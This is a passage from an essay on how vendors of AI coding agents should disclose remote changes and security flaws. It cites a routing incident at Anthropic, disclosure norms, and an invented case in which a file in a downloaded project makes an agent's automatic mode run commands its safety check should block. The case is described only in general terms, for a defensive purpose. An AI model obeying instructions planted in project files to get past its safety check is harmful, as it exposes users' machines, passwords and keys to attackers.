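Status pages are designed to report outages, so a service that answers every request looks healthy even if its answers have become worse. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests to servers set up for a different kind of work. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message misrouted. Users complained of worse answers for weeks before Anthropic published a full explanation on 17 September. Anthropic took time to find this accidental change, but it should not have the same difficulty with changes it makes on purpose.

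### Whether notice helps attackers

Vendors' strongest argument against notice is that announcing a flaw before most customers have the fix shows attackers where to look. Security researchers face the same problem and handle it by delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor meets that deadline, the team waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that people have time to install it.

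From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires vendors to publish a description of each flaw once they release a security update for it, including its severity and what users should do. In justified cases, vendors may wait until users have had a chance to install the update.

A remote switch shortens the wait before publication because it quickly reaches connected clients, leaving mainly the users who don't fetch flags at risk. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose 5,000 of an agent's 100,000 users have turned flags off. If half of those still exposed install the corrected release each day, about 39 remain exposed after a week. If only a tenth do, about 2,390 remain after a week and 210 after a month. A vendor can't easily count people who send no telemetry, so it would do better to set a publication date in advance than to wait for the number to reach zero.

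Waiting longer to disclose a flaw also protects customers less and less. Once the corrected release is out, attackers can compare it with the previous version and work out what changed. With AI models that can analyse code, this may take only hours. Customers who update slowly are then exposed to attackers who know about a flaw they haven't been told about.

This reasoning justifies hiding how a flaw works, but it rarely justifies hiding that the vendor has switched something off. An attacker who runs the agent will see automatic mode disappear, like any other user, and will have that clue even if the vendor says nothing. Without an explanation, honest users will waste time looking for a fault in their configuration.

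The same reason justifies keeping some anti-abuse measures, such as Anthropic's request marker, secret for longer, but a vendor can still disclose in general terms that it looks for abuse. A government may also order secrecy, though Anthropic was able to publish the main points of the June letter within hours.

Security doesn't justify hiding a promotion, a new default, a cheaper model or a timer that stops waiting for the user's answer, because an attacker gains nothing from learning about them. Telling people which version of a prompt they have can spoil an experiment, because they may judge its answers differently. A vendor can instead tell users beforehand that it runs experiments, let them opt out without also blocking fixes, and publish the tested versions afterwards.

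Too many notices would also be a problem, since people stop reading them. Article 19's distinction between minor and more serious harm is a sensible starting point. For coding agents, vendors should also tell users about any change that lets the agent do more without asking, even if most people would call it an improvement.

### A model notice

In an invented example, a coding agent's vendor learns on 2 March 2027 that a file in a downloaded project can make the agent's automatic mode run commands that its safety check should block. The vendor has no corrected release yet, so it uses a feature flag to switch the mode off for everyone.

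**At once**, the client should show this message before the agent's next action:

> We turned off automatic mode at 14:05 UTC today because of a security problem. The agent will now ask before it edits files or runs commands, unless your rules already allow them. Your files and rules have not changed. We will post more details by 14:00 UTC tomorrow.

The message doesn't mention downloaded projects, because mentioning them would tell an attacker how to start. The vendor should also email the same text to users and post it on its status page, because someone who left a job running overnight won't see the message on screen. Users who have turned flags off won't receive the switch at all, so their email needs an extra line explaining how to turn the mode off by hand.

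**After a day**, the vendor has a corrected release. It should email every user again and publish a security advisory:

> Versions 4.2 to 4.6 could run harmful commands in automatic mode if you opened a malicious project. We know of no attacks so far. Version 4.7 fixes this, so please install it today. If you used automatic mode on an unfamiliar project after 10 February, check the session log for commands you don't recognise, and replace any passwords or keys the agent could read. Automatic mode will stay off until at least 9 March. If you need it before then, you can cancel and we will refund the rest of your subscription.

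The vendor withholds the exact contents of the malicious file, but users now know enough to look for damage, which matters more than the technical details. It offers everyone the refund because a court might not treat a week without the mode as minor, and because paying all customers would be quicker than sorting them by country.

**After a month**, the vendor should publish the full account and show a short message in the client:

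> Automatic mode is available again in version 4.7 and later, but it will stay off until you turn it on. It now asks before running any script that came with a downloaded project. Our report explains the flaw, how long it existed, how many people it affected and why our tests missed it.

The client should also keep a list of remote changes, with the date, old value, new value and reason for each. A developer who was on holiday in March could then find out in April why the agent had started asking questions. The vendor did not need permission to switch the mode off, because that only made the agent more cautious. But the user should decide whether to switch it back on, because that lets the agent act alone again.
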